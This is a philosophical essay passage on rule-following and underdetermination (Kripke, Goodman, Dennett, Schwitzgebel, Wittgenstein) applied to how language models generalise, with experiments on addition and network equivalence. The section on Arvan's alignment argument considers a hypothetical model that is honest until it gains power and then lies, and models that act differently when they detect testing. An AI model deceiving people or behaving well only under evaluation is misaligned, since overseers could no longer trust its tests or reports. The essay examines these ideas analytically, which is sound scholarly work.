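Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what a person will answer, while meaning concerns what she ought to answer. He argued that whether a calculator is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to compute. This standard is awkward for learned systems because nobody designed the procedure that a trained network ends up with. The people who train it usually know which function they want, so we can tell from their intentions that an answer is unwanted, but not that it breaks a rule the network follows.

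### Simplicity, bias and learning in the limit

David Lewis accepted the naive answer to Kripke, that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding" is starting to do something different. He concluded that quaddition is a less natural thing to mean, "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both properties like green and functions like addition. Kripke and Crispin Wright raised a different objection to appeals to simplicity, that you know what you mean by "plus" without working out the simplest explanation of your past answers.

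Wright's point does not apply to an engineer studying a model, because she does have to infer its rule from the outside. Her problem is that a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Let "bleen" mean blue before *t* and green afterwards. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the complicated term, defined as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. Predicting a network depends on knowing what is simple for the network, which can surprise people. The horse classifier relied on the watermark, though its users would have thought "horse" the more natural category.

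A learner's tendency to favour some rules over others that fit its data equally well is called its inductive bias. Every learner needs one, because without it the learner would have no basis for resolving the eight-to-eight split in the opening example. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, consider whether such biases answer Kripke. They mention a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but they object that this shows only that somebody could program a transformer to add, not that training would teach it to. That is a fair criticism of the proof, but an answer to Kripke based on inductive bias needs only the weaker claim that real training favours some rules over others. Researchers can check this by training many similar networks and seeing how they treat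 new cases. The results would be evidence about the next network, though they come from outside that network's own record.

Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners who may change their minds as data arrive. For example, a tester can start by accepting the claim that a model generalises from one case in every kind of question, and drop it at the first counterexample. If every kind of question eventually comes up, she will end up with the right opinion after at most one change of mind. But until a counterexample appears, she can't tell whether the claim is true or she just hasn't reached a counterexample yet. Barman and colleagues add that the method works only if the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the cases pile up, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

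### Arvan's argument about alignment

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan applies these puzzles to the safety of language models. He argues that nobody can reliably establish that a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour fits human values. A model might face a practically infinite number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. No test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity. So researchers can't distinguish a model that has learned to tell people the truth from one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules fit all the evidence from before that date. Arvan thinks studying a network's internal workings doesn't help, because those observations are finite too.

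That midnight has passed without any model taking power, but the argument, like grue, works equally well with a later date. If it succeeds, it also applies to people and to the sciences. An accountant's spotless record fits both "honest" and "honest until 2031", and every measurement of copper's conductivity so far fits the hypothesis that copper will stop conducting next week. Children learn words even though many meanings fit the situations in which they hear them. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) quotes Quine's example of a foreign word, "gavagai", which people use when a rabbit is present. It could mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of one, and speakers would agree that the word applied in the same situations whichever it meant.

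Arvan's own remedy faces the same difficulty. He suggests controlling models as we control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. We believe deterrence works because it has worked before, but that record also fits the rule "deterrence works until 2031". If a finite record can never support a conclusion about new conditions, the record of deterrence can't support the conclusion that it will keep working.

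His argument shows that no set of tests *proves* which function a model has learned. To conclude that tests provide no good evidence, he would also need to show that the rival functions are about as plausible as the ordinary one, which doesn't follow from there being infinitely many of them. In the opening example, eight of the 16 remaining rules predict each answer, but each answer doesn't necessarily have a probability of one half, because the probability depends on how the model came to have its rule.

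Some of Arvan's rival rules are quite plausible, however, regardless of how many rules fit the record. Plenty of people follow the rule "behave well when someone is checking", whereas a rule that changes at an arbitrary midnight is odd because nothing in training would favour it. Arvan notes that language models can detect when researchers are testing them, so a model could learn to act differently on tests. More tests of the same sort wouldn't reveal the difference. This worry is much more specific than Kripke's or Goodman's.

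### Sums longer than the training sums

Barman and colleagues looked for quus-like behaviour in real networks. They trained language models on 50,000 additions of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on numbers of the same lengths, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They also gave some models extra help, either input features that represent each number's value or an "abacus" scheme that marks each digit's column but does no carrying.

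| Model and training | Longest training numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, abacus | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

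The plain Llama model would have scored very well on tests within the trained range, but those tests would not have distinguished addition from a function that matches it up to 15 digits and gives wrong answers for longer numbers. The Qwen results also illustrate inductive bias, because the model trained on sums of the same lengths but extended what it had learned differently depending on the kind of help it received.

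These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show how well the leading systems add. They are useful here because the researchers knew exactly where the training sums stopped. Someone testing a commercial model seldom knows which cases are new to it.

### Finding a formula and using it

A wrong answer can come from having the wrong rule or from misapplying the right one. To separate the two, Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day; she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first had to use a list of variables to write a formula for Janet's income, in this case (a − b − c)d. A second prompt gave the model its own formula and the laboratory's numbers, for which the answer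 is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problem directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to go through their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent, a considerable difference that the direct scores did not show.

The researchers then made the numbers in the second problem much larger, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, though it still found the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time. Most of Qwen3-32B's trouble was probably with multiplying and subtracting huge numbers, which it had to do with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. It did little better, at 45.3 per cent, when it received the large numbers already matched to their variables and solved the problem directly. The lower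 scores therefore don't show that these models can't apply a formula.

In another experiment, the prompt spelled out a procedure for adding column by column, and the model had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Given 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, and its written steps led to 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Over all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. The written procedure usually did not produce the correct sums, so the model conformed to addition without following the rule it had been given.

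### No rule, or a rule badly carried out?

A person who adds two 35-digit numbers in her head will also almost certainly get the answer wrong, but nobody would conclude that she never learned to add. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to get gradually worse as it runs out of memory and precision, so they take a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that it has learned something tied to its training range.

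A simple calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose the plain Llama model really did add column by column and made random slips at a constant rate. If it scored 94 per cent on sums of up to 15 digits, it would still score well over 80 per cent at 17 digits. It actually scored 0.1 per cent on 16 and 17 digits, so random slips at a constant rate can't explain the drop.

A sudden collapse can still be a failure of execution if one necessary step stops working at the boundary. The model never had to add numbers with a sixteenth digit during training, and it may have been unable to line up the columns. A clerk whose printed form has 15 columns would also fail abruptly at 16 digits, however well she could add. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test whether a model can represent longer numbers as well as whether it can add them, and that their experiments don't fully separate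 the two.

In the abacus experiment, marking the columns raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest sums from zero to 34.2 per cent without any help with carrying. This seems to favour the clerk's explanation, but the researchers trained that model with the column marks from the start. It may have learned a different procedure from the plain model, in which case its success doesn't show that the plain model could already add and only needed help with alignment. A better test would give the column marks to an already trained model, if it could use them without further training.

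Wrong answers might also help identify the rule. Smith's mistakes, for instance, appear only in sums that require carrying, which is good reason to think she is adding with that step missing. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong hides patterns like this. A model that produces nonsense at 16 digits and one that gets every column right but drops the leading digit both score zero, though the second looks much more like the clerk whose form is too short.

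## Same outputs, different methods

A complete record of a system's answers would show whether it computes plus or quus, but not what method it uses. A child who works out 7 × 6 by adding six sevens and a child who has memorised the times tables both say 42. Two systems are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, though they may work in very different ways.

### Rules redescribed as similarities

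One objection is that there is no real difference in method to discover, because the words "rule" and "similarity" are so elastic that each covers the other. Hahn and Chater set this out as a "mimicry argument". Take any rule R, which gives an output R(x) for each input x, and define the dissimilarity D of two inputs like this:

- D(x, y) = 0, if R(x) = R(y)
- D(x, y) = 1, otherwise

If R is the rule that furry, barking things are dogs, and two animals are at distance 0 when R gives them the same label and distance 1 when it doesn't, then a poodle and a wolfhound are at distance 0, and a poodle and a canary are at distance 1. A system could store one dog and one non-dog, and give each new animal the label of whichever is at distance 0. It would label every animal as R does. Conversely, any procedure for measuring similarity can be written as a rule.

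The "builder" rule, which requires at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body and spots), is a less contrived example. One system stores that rule and checks each animal against it. Another stores a prototype builder with all three features and accepts any animal that shares at least two of them. A third, a single-layer network, receives a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, adds them up, and outputs "builder" if the total is above 1.5. All three systems accept the same four of the eight possible combinations of features.

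Hahn and Chater reply that D isn't a measure of similarity. Similarity depends on the properties that things share, comes in degrees, and is greatest between identical things. D depends on only one property, has just two values, and makes a poodle as similar to a wolfhound as to itself. It also can't be calculated without first applying R. As for the reverse argument, a system may have its similarity measure built in without containing a statement of it, just as a system may have modus ponens built in. If it does contain a statement of the measure, it applies a rule, but one so general that calling the system "rule-based" would be uninformative.

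Hahn and Chater conclude that the three builder systems use different methods. The first strictly matches an animal to a stored rule, the second compares it with a stored description, and the network doesn't match it to anything. But a tester who has only the eight answers still can't tell which method a system uses. For evidence, Hahn and Chater point to "secondary properties", such as how a system learns, how easily someone can modify it and how it behaves under noise.

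The two builder systems are equivalent only for clear pictures, and noise could easily make their answers differ. Suppose a blurred picture gives long legs a strength of 0.9, and an angular body and spots 0.4 each. If the rule system counts a feature as present above 0.5, it finds one feature and rejects the animal. The network adds the strengths, gets 1.7 and accepts the animal.

### Block's table of conversations

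The best-known example of a system that produces matching behaviour by a very different method is a machine described in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block invented it to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The word "capacity" protects this view from some familiar objections. A paralysed person and a genius playing dumb both have the capacity, even though neither replies sensibly. And although an actor can pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

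Block imagines a machine that converses sensibly for an hour by looking up its replies. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time. In his example, a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can continue like this for the full hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

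Block compares the machine to a chess player called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop crediting him with the play, even though his moves are the same. Block calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He accepts that Martians with a psychology quite different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as the machine's, rule intelligence out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

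The example also applies to rules of reasoning. If Aunt Bertha always generalises from one case, the machine will do so too, whether the judge asks about chess clubs, towns or firms. The same tape search produces all those replies, but it also produces the replies about the weather. So even if the rule guided Aunt Bertha, it doesn't guide the machine, because the machine has no common factor for generalising from one case, of the kind Davies required for tacit knowledge.

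Nobody could build the full machine. If the judge chose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the tape would have to cover 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A tester can therefore be sure that no real chatbot works entirely like this, but only because storage is limited. She couldn't work it out from the replies alone. A table of answers to a few thousand questions about clubs and towns would fit on a phone, so she can't use storage limits to rule out a table when the test is that narrow.

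### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists describe cases like these using terms from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, on the same functional architecture, or set of basic operations. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, checks only for weak equivalence.

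Richardson and colleagues apply the terms to Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues call Centaur "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition. Even that may overstate the similarity, since they also report that Centaur stops matching people's choices when small changes in wording alter how people understand a task.

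Psychologists can't directly observe the algorithm a person uses, so they often rely on timing. The child who adds sevens should take longer over 7 × 9 than over 7 × 2, while the child who knows the tables should take about as long over either. But inferring steps from times is only as reliable as the assumptions about which steps are basic and how long each one takes. Pylyshyn therefore argued in *Computation and cognition* (1980) that researchers must establish the architecture independently of the algorithm. He proposed that an operation belongs to the architecture only if a person's beliefs and goals can't alter it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that neither timing nor people's reports can favour one program over another unless each type of state in the program corresponds to a type of brain state, so psychologists have to work closely with brain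 researchers.

Timing is less useful for language models. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, whether the question is easy or hard.

### Anderson's argument about pictures and statements

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people forming a mental image store something like a picture or a set of abstract statements about what is where. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural experiments couldn't settle the matter. An experiment can only test a form of storage together with the processes that use it, and a suitable change in the processes can make up for any difference in storage.

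His proof divides thinking into three stages: encoding a stimulus (E), transforming the result (T) and decoding it into a response (D). Let f translate each representation in one theory into a representation in its rival, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. The rival theory can then use these stages:

- E* = E, then f
- T* = f⁻¹, then T, then f
- D* = f⁻¹, then D

When the stages run in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it. This leaves E, then T, then D, so the rival predicts the same response as the original to every stimulus.

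Two devices can double numbers by different methods. The obvious design stores 8 as 8 and doubles it to get 16. Another design stores each number as an exponent of 2. It encodes 8 as 3, because 2³ = 8, adds 1 to get 4, and decodes that as 2⁴ = 16. The two devices always give the same output. The second device doesn't have to turn 3 back into 8, double it and encode 16 as 4, because adding 1 gets from 3 to 4 directly. Anderson thought that real cases would usually allow a similar shortcut.

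The proof requires the rival to preserve every distinction the original makes. If a later question depends on what the armoured chess player was wearing, a model that stores the player only as "one striking member" can't imitate one that also stores the armour. So behaviour can at least show that a system has kept a detail.

Psychologists also measure response times and errors, but Anderson argued that different methods could produce the same response times. He used an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard as an example. People saw a tilted letter, such as an R, and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, they turn a mental picture of the letter a little at a time until it is upright, so they take longer over letters that are tilted further. But they could go through the same number of steps using a list of statements about the letter's strokes and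 angles, if they changed the stated angles by a few degrees at each step.

It seems odd for a list to change the angle gradually when it could replace the old angle with the right one immediately. Anderson would say that gradual turning is an assumption about the process, and that there is no good reason to tie it to pictures. A computer can also turn a picture by any angle in one operation. A more serious difficulty is that he could guarantee matching times only by assuming that the rival can translate, transform and translate back in the time the original takes just to transform. He admitted that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds.

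Errors raise a similar difficulty. If the stored result in the ordinary doubling device drifts upwards by 0.1, the device gives 16.1 for 16 and 1,024.1 for 1,024. The same drift in the rival gives about 17.1 and 1,097, because a small change in a power changes a large number by a large amount. To make the outputs match again, Anderson would have to assume that stored values drift differently in the rival, and someone who knew how they drift could check that assumption.

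Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. The reply listed five fallacies, including the claim that behavioural data can't distinguish rival models. The theorem does establish that a rival model is available if its speeds and errors can be chosen freely. Each independent fact about speeds and errors restricts that choice. Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice between models, and that decisive physiological data could settle it.

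### The clock and the pizza

A network that chooses among several answers scores each one and outputs the answer with the highest score. The scores contain more information than the answer alone. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used these scores in *The Clock and the Pizza* to argue that small networks had learned different algorithms for the same task, addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both make 1.

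Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on.

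The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the harder it is to tell which slice it belongs to. In suitable units, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 whatever the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, the pizza algorithm scores it |cos(15° × (a − b))|, where a and b are the numbers. This is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although the answer is the same, and it is zero for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

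"The Clock and the Pizza" measures how much a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, on a scale where values near 0 indicate strong dependence. The paper classes a standard network, at 0.85, as a clock, and a network whose attention was held constant, at 0.17, as a pizza. Someone could tell these networks apart from their scores for the right answers, but not from the answers alone.

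It is less clear that the difference in scores revealed a difference in algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. On this account, each group of units in the network supports a set of candidate answers, and the network outputs the answer with the most combined support.

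Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then analysed the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found that the supposed clock network also had the pizza's disc of midpoints and depended on the distance between the numbers. They also found the two designs almost indistinguishable across hundreds of other networks, and concluded that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the scores separated two networks that used the same method. Both groups could inspect every weight, so they disagreed partly about how much two procedures can differ and still count as one algorithm.

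### Two networks that no number of trials can separate

Sometimes even the probabilities of the outputs match. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks of unreliable units. Each unit normally switches on when an odd number of its inputs are on. One network is recurrent: its units feed back into one another, and the input reaches the output through all the other units. The other is a chain, with a single path from input to output. When a tester sets the input, waits two steps and reads the output, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability, whatever the input.

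More trials can't help her. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the recurrent network by the result's probability in that network divided by its probability in the chain. Here the two probabilities are always equal, so the odds never change. If she also records one unit inside the network, she can expect the odds to grow by a factor of about 1.19 per trial, reaching 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time. If she records all four units, about four trials are enough.

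He and colleagues proved that, for every recurrent network, a network without feedback can match its input–output behaviour at any one chosen delay. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, derive a similar limit from a definition. They first count two states of a system as the same if both would lead to the same outputs under every possible series of future inputs. By that standard, a recurrent network and a complete look-up table with the same behaviour have the same structure. To distinguish them, Kanai and Ma add readings of internal states and the effects of changing those states.

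Networks trained in the ordinary way can also reach equal scores through different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find the smallest group of units that carried the answer, they copied units' activity from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four, a difference that their accuracy didn't show. The difference doesn't prove that the networks use different algorithms, since three units in one network might share a job that two do in another.

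He and colleagues constructed exact equivalences, but each holds only for a particular delay or set of recordings, and a different recording or an intervention breaks it. Whether two systems behave alike therefore depends on how much we count as behaviour. A user who sees only that two models call the chess club eccentric may be unable to tell them apart, while a developer who also sees the probability each model gave that word could easily do so. If the models also match in those probabilities, their timing and their handling of garbled questions, the developer will have to look inside the models to distinguish them.

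## Views on which behaviour can be enough

Several philosophers think the developer doesn't need to look inside the system. They hold that what a system believes, or which rule it follows, depends on what it does and would do, and that its machinery matters only because it produces that behaviour. To compare their views, imagine two language models, Single and Patchwork, that answer every question alike, even when users challenge them. Single uses one mechanism whenever it generalises from a single case, while Patchwork uses thousands of unrelated mechanisms, such as one for chess clubs and another for small towns. Only Single meets Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge of the rule.

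### Ryle on practice without stated rules

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), opposed the theory that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. People can consider a rule well or badly, since they can pick an irrelevant rule or misjudge how it applies to the case. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering a rule, the earlier act would need one too, and nobody could ever start. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) describes a similar regress, in which Achilles keeps adding premises to justify a single inference and never reaches the conclusion.

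Ryle concluded that practice comes before theory. People argued well long before Aristotle wrote down rules of argument. A boy can learn chess without hearing its rules, by watching games and noticing which of his own moves other players reject. His knowledge of the rules consists in the moves he makes, avoids and won't let his opponent make.

One good move doesn't show skill at chess, because a drunk may make a brilliant move by luck. Ryle would look at the drunk's other moves, and at what he would have done if the position had been different. Ryle also distinguished skill from habit, because a skilled person adjusts to new circumstances and keeps learning from mistakes instead of repeating the same action. Single and Patchwork adjust in the same way, so on Ryle's view they have the same skills.

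Jerry Fodor replied in 1968 that the regress arises only if *every* step needs its own instruction. A person could tie her shoes by consulting stored instructions, provided that they end in elementary operations her nervous system can carry out without instructions. So Ryle's regress shows only that some intelligent steps don't involve consulting a rule. Ryle's example of the chess-playing boy is a better argument, because it is hard to deny that the boy knows how to play. But Ryle's account doesn't give the explanation Fodor wanted of why the boy's moves are legal.

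### Dennett's queen

Someone playing against a chess computer can usually predict its moves better by asking what a player who wanted to win would do in that position than by studying its circuits or program. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He holds that if treating a system as having certain beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does, the system really has them.

*Real Patterns* (1991) explains how an attribution can be correct and not just convenient. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, even after adding the exceptions. Suppose a tester has 10,000 yes/no answers from a model about whether a group shares some feature. Listing them takes 10,000 binary digits. The sentence "yes if the question describes one striking member, otherwise no" takes about 500. If the sentence is wrong for 200 answers, she can list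 those by number at 14 digits each, which adds 2,800. The total is about 3,300 digits, a third of the full list, so the pattern is real. It is equally real in Single and in Patchwork, because their answers are the same.

Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which observer was right. He therefore accepted some of the underdetermination that Quine's critics hoped to remove.

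*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the remark behind Dennett's example of the chess program and its queen. The designer of a rival program said, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." No line of the program's code corresponds to this remark, but it is useful because opponents can count on chasing that queen around the board.

Cummins objects that the remark lumps together programs that work quite differently. One program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with them. If its scoring system favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Another program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

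These two programs would behave differently against a beginner, who wouldn't know how to draw the queen out. The designer's remark would then predict only the first program's play, so Dennett could agree that the remark is true only of that program. Cummins's example shows that an observer can easily see too little behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

Cummins has another objection, which observing more games wouldn't answer. Even if the program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", he would deny that it believes it should deploy its queen early. It would execute the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. For Cummins, a belief must be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in response to evidence. Much of this would show up in behaviour, since a player who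 believed in early queen moves might give them up after losing enough queens. But Cummins also requires a representation, so he and Dennett would still disagree about a system like Block's table machine, which behaves correctly throughout.

### Belief as a profile of responses

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that having a belief is just having enough of the right dispositions across a wide range of situations. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but an alien with the same tendencies and a completely different brain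 would be just as extraverted.

This allows for intermediate cases. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a mother says her son doesn't smoke marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks she partly believes what she says and partly doesn't, and that there is nothing more to find out. He could describe a model the same way if it generalised from one chess player to the whole club but condemned such reasoning when asked about it.

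His profiles include conscious experiences, so he thinks that a system with none could at best be an in-between believer. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which drops the requirement of experience. A language model believes* something if it:

- consistently says so when asked
- often says so when it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
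- keeps to it unless it receives contrary evidence

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met this standard for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), also treated stability as the crucial question. They considered models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of real beliefs and desires.

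Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that Schwitzgebel leaves out what explains the profile. They cite an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People picking out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people picking out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that the two groups represented the task differently, and that a representation containing "not" takes more work to apply. They object that Schwitzgebel could add slowness to the second group's profile but couldn't explain why it belongs there.

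In another example, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. They then responded faster to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. Simple association between the two numbers would probably have sped up responses in both directions, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people's minds automatically apply a rule like modus ponens to thoughts of the right form.

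This dispute is about whether inner structure is part of what believing is, not whether behaviour can be evidence of that structure, since both experiments measured behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that findings about human architecture belong to the science of humans, and that a general account of belief shouldn't exclude aliens or machines for being built differently. He also denies that people who explain an action by a belief must have an inner cause in mind. A glass can break because it is fragile, although fragility is only a disposition.

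Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that fragility alone doesn't break a glass, since something must also strike it, and that a full explanation has to identify the events and structures involved. The same disagreement applies to what it means to behave in a certain way *because* of a rule. If this can mean the same as when we say a glass broke because it was fragile, both Single and Patchwork follow the rule of generalising from one case, but if the rule must correspond to a particular cause, Patchwork doesn't follow it.

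The fragile-glass reading leaves out a practical difference. As with Evans's two kinds of speaker, training the models to stop generalising about chess clubs might change all of Single's answers but only a few of Patchwork's. Schwitzgebel could count this as a difference in their dispositions, because they would respond differently to training. But the more such responses a superficialist counts as dispositions, the harder it is to find two systems that share a profile and work differently.

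### Correction by a shared standard

The views so far describe what a system tends to do, so they cannot easily explain how it could tend to do the wrong thing. Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work suggests that the standard comes from outside the individual. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil insists he is carrying on in the same way. Giving him a formula won't help if he applies it in the same odd way.

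Wittgenstein responded that people follow rules as part of a practice that other people train them in. He held that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so there has to be some way of being wrong. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, describe a visitor who is quiet in a cemetery. She may be showing respect, or she may have a sore throat and never have heard of the custom. On the practice view, whether she is following the custom depends on whether she treats talking loudly there as a mistake and accepts correction if she does it.

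Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, use another of Wittgenstein's examples, the order "leave the room and don't leave the room". Wittgenstein thought the order baffles us because nobody has trained us in a use for it. With training, it could come to mean leaving the room mentally but not physically. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya conclude that people, too, agree about rules only because they share training and a way of life. They recommend studying what machines do with instructions instead of asking whether machines have the right inner states.

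Kripke built his own solution to the plus and quus puzzle on these ideas. He conceded to the sceptic that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that she means plus. But other people are entitled to say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they can correct her when an answer differs. On this view, Smith's failure to carry is a mistake by the standard that the people around her apply.

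Kripke's critics object that a community has only a finite record too. Everyone's sums so far fit some version of quus that differs from plus at numbers nobody has reached. And if being right just meant agreeing with everyone else, a mistake that everyone made wouldn't be a mistake. Kripke avoided the second problem by describing only the conditions under which people may say that someone follows a rule, without defining correctness as agreement. His critics still ask what makes such a statement true.

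Single and Patchwork would receive the same corrections and react to them in the same way, so Kripke's community would have no reason to treat them differently.

### Sellars on bees and trainers

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars looked for something between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it. If children learned a language by obeying its rules, they would already need a language to understand those rules. But it is no accident that children end up speaking as the rules require, so "merely conforming" is too weak a description.

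Sellars called the intermediate category pattern-governed behaviour. His example was the dance by which a bee directs other bees to flowers. The bee doesn't know the pattern or intend to produce it. Still, each turn and wiggle occurs because it belongs to the pattern, since earlier bees that danced this way found more food and left more offspring.

For children, trainers take the place of evolution. Sellars later distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, but only its owner can act on that rule, by repairing the clock. Children ought to call red things red, and parents who know this correct them until they do. The rule helps cause the child's behaviour because the *parents* know it. This avoids the argument behind Rosenberg's verdict on the pigeon, because that argument assumed that a rule can be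 a cause only if the agent has it in mind.

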